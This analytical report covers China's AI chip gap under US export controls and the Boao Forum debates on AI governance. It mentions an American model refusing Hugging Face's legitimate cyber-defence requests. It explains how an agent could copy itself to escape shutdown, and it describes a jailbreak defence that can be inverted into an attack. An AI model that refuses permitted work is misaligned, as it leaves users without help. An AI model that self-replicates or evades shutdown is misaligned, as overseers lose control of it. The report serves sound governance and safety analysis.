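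The controls partly explain the gap. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it packs transistors about half as densely as Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier, TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Its leading chip in 2025 also used processors from TSMC. Some of the growth since Boao therefore came from getting round the controls, and that part can't continue once the stockpile runs out. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

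Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap in computing power between China and the US. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings. From this they estimated how much power the computers inside could use, and then how many chips Huawei had probably installed. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

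Huawei will "almost certainly not" catch up with Nvidia by 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Chinese contacts gave a similar estimate, roughly five years, to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, who visited Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

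Zheng's prediction was for 2035 to 2040, so none of this refutes it. He was also talking about AI innovations in certain sectors, not chips. There is already a small example of what he had in mind, though one emergency falls far short of dependence. After a cyber incident in 2026, the American company Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for its defence because an American model had refused its requests.

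### Close behind, on American chips

The best Chinese open models were only about three months behind in December 2026, but most of them were not trained on Chinese hardware. Chinese labs still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they used through partners abroad. Zhipu is a partial exception, having trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". The models' progress therefore gives limited support to the backfire argument, even if models matter more than chips.

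Chinese users rented remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. That is more than Huawei's whole output for the year.

DeepSeek is a weak example for the same reason. Participants at Boao cited it as proof that restrictions speed up Chinese innovation, but it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive. Wang Zhongyuan, head of the newly listed Beijing Academy, praised the company for training a model on a par with GPT-4 "despite limited computing power", Cheng reported.

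But efficiency is no lasting advantage over a rival with more chips, because the rival can use the same methods. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and the software it released for Ascend in December 2026 also supports Nvidia's Blackwell. According to 凤凰网, the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design. If so, what Chinese engineers learned under the controls helped Nvidia, whose chips China couldn't buy.

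### How the rules have changed since Boao

US policy has moved in both directions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Washington later argued about selling China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. This fits Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and three million would be over three times Huawei's output. The think tank also claimed that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would remain below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output at nearly four times Nvidia's.

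A US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 H100s, so a cluster like the one that trained V3 would be well above it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule also tightens controls on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a higher risk of diversion to China. These limits on other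 countries fit poorly with Zeng's picture of a future shaped by nearly 200 countries.

Chinese labs had a way round the controls for most of the time since Boao, so their success in that period is weak evidence of how they would do on Chinese chips alone. The real test of the backfire argument has only just begun, and Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag is a forecast of how it might go.

### Have the controls failed?

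The controls have not backfired so far, if their aim was to slow China down. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs treat the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but still want more high-end chips and lose engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones. Graylin himself thinks the controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because China's adaptations may last longer than America's rules. In March 2025 the Commerce Department stated a narrower aim, to keep high-performance computing from China's military, and there is too little public evidence to say whether the controls have achieved it.

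Several people at the Chinese labs also argued that the controls could make AI less safe, because a lab short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing. This would be a different kind of backfiring from the one Zheng and Fey described. The argument is plausible, but the people making it want the chips, and the same report found that the labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

Chinese companies' requests are better evidence. The visitors heard requests for removal from American restriction lists more often than any other, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their designations. Companies don't usually lobby against restrictions that help them. Huawei, which has accepted its listing as permanent, did not make this request. It also has the most to lose if Nvidia comes back.

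## What did the sessions propose on AI safety and governance, and what came of it?

The reported speakers on the 26 March governance panel were Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Esko Aho and Lu Jinghui. Huanqiu gives the fullest account, with a few sentences on each. Chen and colleagues add a direct quotation from Zhang and remarks by other people elsewhere at the Forum.

Zhang argued that AI's risks would multiply as it became more capable and moved from information (chatbots, for example) into physical systems such as driverless cars, and then into biology through brain interfaces. This is presumably because people can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer but not a driverless car's wrong turn.

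Zhang then distinguished two dangers. He said one is loss of control, since agents plan, learn and try things out for themselves, and nobody can fully control how they reach their goals. The other is misuse by people with bad intentions. He wanted red lines for these risks, such as a rule that agents must not copy themselves.

### Why self-copying matters

A model is a set of files, so an agent could in principle copy itself if it had access to its own weights, a second computer powerful enough to run them, and a way to start the copy there with the same goal. If it copied itself, switching off the original would no longer stop the agent. The operators would have to find every copy, and each copy could make more.

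Most other safety measures rely on being able to switch a system off. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that Zeng co-led and Zhang contributed to, recommends keeping human takeover, rollback and shutdown available for the most dangerous systems. These measures all depend on somebody knowing where the system is running. The full R1 is so large that it couldn't easily run undetected, but a model small enough for a laptop could.

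The red line predated the forum. Zhang had founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The World Internet Conference report cites the statement from the group's 2024 meeting in Beijing as one of its sources for a list of red lines: unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. "Unauthorised" distinguishes the danger, a copy that no human approved, from the extra copies of a model that cloud companies routinely start when demand rises.

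The ban does much less to address Zhang's second danger, because people who want to misuse an open-weight model, such as the models Zhang praised DeepSeek for releasing, can copy it themselves.

Misuse has since become the more urgent of Zhang's two concerns. When the Dialogues met in London in April 2026, the participants, Zhang among them, warned that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow and treated loss of control as a later risk. They also wanted legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, delay a model's release. The full statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, calls such delays "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". Zhang can consistently welcome R1 and want more dangerous models tested before anyone releases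 them openly, but few of the people praising open models at Boao mentioned the need for such tests.

### Does safety make models less capable?

Zeng argued that AI safety and development need not hold each other back. He said new research had found that improving a large model's safety has an almost negligible effect on its ability to solve problems. People could have both the fish and the bear's paw, he told reporters, reversing a saying of the philosopher Mencius about having to choose between two good things.

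None of the Boao reports names the research. It was probably an experiment by Zeng's own group, described in *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A *jailbreak* is a prompt that tricks a model into giving a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. The group's defence changes the model's internal state while the model processes the prompt, so the model needs no retraining.

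The researchers first ran harmless and harmful prompts through a model and recorded its *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then found the direction in which these states varied most, which separated the two kinds of prompt. For each new prompt, they pushed the state along that direction:

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

Here h is the original state, d is the safety direction, and m is a mask that keeps only about the largest 5 percent of d's components. α sets the strength of the push.

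They tested nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. To measure usefulness, they had another model compare the defended and undefended models' answers to ordinary requests. A score of 50 means no difference.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the defence | Attacks blocked with it | Usefulness with it (50 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
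| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4 |

These are good results, and they support Zeng up to a point. On one model the group also ran a standard knowledge test, and the score rose slightly, from 66.7 to 67.4. (Two of the nine models have the same figures in 15 of 16 places in the results table. That is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the evidence really covers eight.)

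But keeping the loss of usefulness small depends on choosing α well, and the researchers tuned it separately for each model. As they raised it, the models refused more and became less useful, which the researchers call an "inherent trade-off between safety and utility". In one example, the highest setting made a model refuse to write a friendly letter celebrating a colleague's biracial marriage.

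The group's tests covered everyday requests, general knowledge and common sense, but not the hard mathematics or long tasks that most people would call problem-solving. The group defined safety as refusing harmful requests, so its results don't show whether an agent would copy itself. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also turn the defence into an attack by making α negative.

In the month of the conference, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger loss in performance in *Safety Tax*. They retrained reasoning models, the type that R1 had made famous, on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, taught a model to refuse after a short, fixed thought. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. For their main model, s1.1-32B, they averaged the scores on three tests of mathematics and science.

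| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

The more thorough method nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's accuracy, leaving it worse at these tests than the ordinary chat model it came from. Training that chat model to reason had also made it less safe, raising its rate of harmful answers from 16.7 percent to 60.4 percent.

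The drop in test scores varied a lot between models. After training on SafeChain, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored only about one point lower on a science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Another model scored eight points lower and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model's score fell less because SafeChain's examples had come from a closely related model.

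Later work fits that explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting safety examples to match how the target model already writes. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with the DirectRefusal examples and 21.2 percent with another set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies still leave a slight loss. In November 2026, *SAVeR²* proposed another remedy, which rewards a model for safe behaviour that software can check. The continued work on remedies suggests that the loss is not always negligible.

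So Zeng was right that making a model safer doesn't have to make it much less capable, but his evidence was too narrow to support a general rule. The tests and delays that the London group wanted would also take time, and a company competing with others may mind that more than losing a point on a benchmark.

### Principles, phone standards and flexible rules

Jiang Xiaojuan thought that AI governance had made little progress since the Asilomar principles of 2017, in which leading figures in AI set out how to keep the technology beneficial. She said many principles had never got beyond discussion. Chen and colleagues don't say where she made the remark. Her criticism is fair about international rules, but less so about national ones. China had regulated generative AI services since 2023, the European Union had passed its AI Act in 2024, and Chinese regulators had published rules on labelling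 AI-made content twelve days before the panel met.

CGTN's *Former Finnish prime minister praises development of AI, calls for global rules* (2025) reports Aho's general position that AI will bring huge benefits but needs global rules. On the panel, he proposed that governments, companies and scientists work out technical standards together, as they did for early mobile networks. He said countries that started late could then use the standards to catch up.

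Phone manufacturers follow the standard without being forced to, because a phone that ignores it can't connect to the network. AI developers lack that incentive, since a model that ignores a safety standard still works and may reach customers sooner. Aho's approach suits matters where developers gain from compatibility, such as how agents from different companies exchange messages or how software recognises a label on an AI-made image, but it would do less to stop an agent copying itself.

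Lu, vivo's chief security officer, said that countries govern in such different ways that AI needs "dynamic, agile" rules. Flexible rules make sense for products that change every few months, and they also suit phone makers like vivo. They are in tension with Zhang's red lines, which are meant to stay fixed. A government could have both by fixing a few prohibitions and revising its other rules often, but Huanqiu reports no exchange between the two men about this.

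People outside the panel were more concerned with who makes the rules. On the competitiveness panel, Guo Yike said all of humanity had created AI and should supervise it, and that the retreat from globalisation made this more urgent. Guy Ryder, a UN under-secretary-general, told reporters that only a handful of countries were taking part in international talks on AI, and said he hoped China would share its experience. Beijing Review reported that Youngsuk Chi, who had complained that no accepted global mechanism existed, wanted countries to drop their "nationalistic winner-take-all mindset". None of the three explained how to persuade the leading countries to cooperate.

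### What could the proposed bodies enforce?

The governance panel ended with a proposal for global institutions. Huanqiu reported that the UN would be a platform for building consensus, with many other organisations involved, while one new body would set technical standards and another would coordinate policy. In Lily Lyu's slightly different account for Daryo, participants agreed on an inclusive global institution built from the bottom up, and "others" proposed an economic policy framework and a technical regulator like the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. If she is right, the participants may have agreed only on the inclusive institution.

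The UN could make a red line more legitimate but would have little power to enforce it. General Assembly resolutions don't bind member states, and both the US and China can veto binding decisions in the Security Council. A policy body could compare national rules and point out gaps, but governments would be free to ignore its findings.

The standards body might achieve the most, although standards are usually voluntary. Companies have a stronger reason to follow them when a government writes them into law or a large customer refuses to buy anything else. The body could define what would violate the ban on self-copying and design a test for it. Somebody would still need access to unreleased models to run the test, and the power to block the release of any model that failed.

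Few countries are ready to do that. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 of them on public information up to August 2026 and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for restricting what deployed AI systems may do. The same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents.

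### From Boao to Shanghai

The UN part of the proposal now exists in some form. An independent scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Neither resulted from the Boao proposal, because UN members had agreed in September 2024 to create both.

At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, four months after Boao, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li described global AI governance as fragmented and wanted countries to coordinate their rules. The conference also adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan.

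Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Xinhua would surely have mentioned the United States if it had signed. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping announced that the organisation had "come into being", though such treaties normally need ratification before they take effect.

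WAICO resembles the policy body that the panel wanted, but there is no evidence that the idea came from the panel. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish members. Even with such powers, WAICO could not enforce a red line on most of the world's strongest models, because China is the only named member that is home to leading AI developers.

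The Chinese leadership had become more explicit about safety by then. Ding had not mentioned safety in his keynote at Boao, but Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said AI must always stay under human control and called for measures "to forestall loss of control". But his specific promises were about access. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, help regional groups set up centres for applying AI, and bring its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries.

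### Red lines and markets at Boao in 2026

Red lines came up again at the Forum's next conference, in March 2026. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* reports that Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, called for clear red lines on how people apply AI. The article is about lost jobs and data security rather than agents escaping control, so the shared phrase doesn't mean that Zhang's proposal had been accepted.

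Jiang appears to have changed her mind about markets since 2025, when Cheng reported that she trusted them to resolve "these challenges". In 2026 she said AI could not be left entirely to market forces, and the government must step in when technology does people extreme harm.

The two remarks probably concern different problems. In 2025 she had just been talking about DeepSeek breaking monopolies, and competition is a plausible remedy for a monopoly. In 2026 she meant companies that use AI simply to replace workers, without improving a service or helping the environment. Competition makes that problem worse, because a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. She had also complained in 2025 that governance principles were going unused, which suggests she didn't expect markets to solve everything even then.

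Zhang had made his proposal more practical. According to an article on the World Internet Conference's site, he proposed three measures at a forum in 2026, apparently the same one: labelling AI-generated content, making every agent traceable to somebody accountable, and banning unrestricted self-replication. The word "unrestricted" is new, and it leaves room for copying that humans have approved. Traceability would help with enforcement, since nobody can punish a breach without knowing whose agent committed it. At the same event, Jiang repeated her complaint that governance had stayed largely conceptual, this time applying it to a whole decade.

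### China's own rules

China's regulators had done more than that complaint suggests. They issued labelling rules in March 2025. In April 2026 they followed with interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions or personalities, and in May with "implementation opinions", a form of policy guidance, on agents. Regulating one type of product at a time is close to what Lu had recommended, although there is no sign that his remarks influenced anyone.

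A broader law may follow. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported. A national law could make it an offence to release an agent that copies itself without permission, and Chinese courts could enforce it against Chinese companies. Neither WAICO nor the UN dialogue can impose or enforce such a ban.
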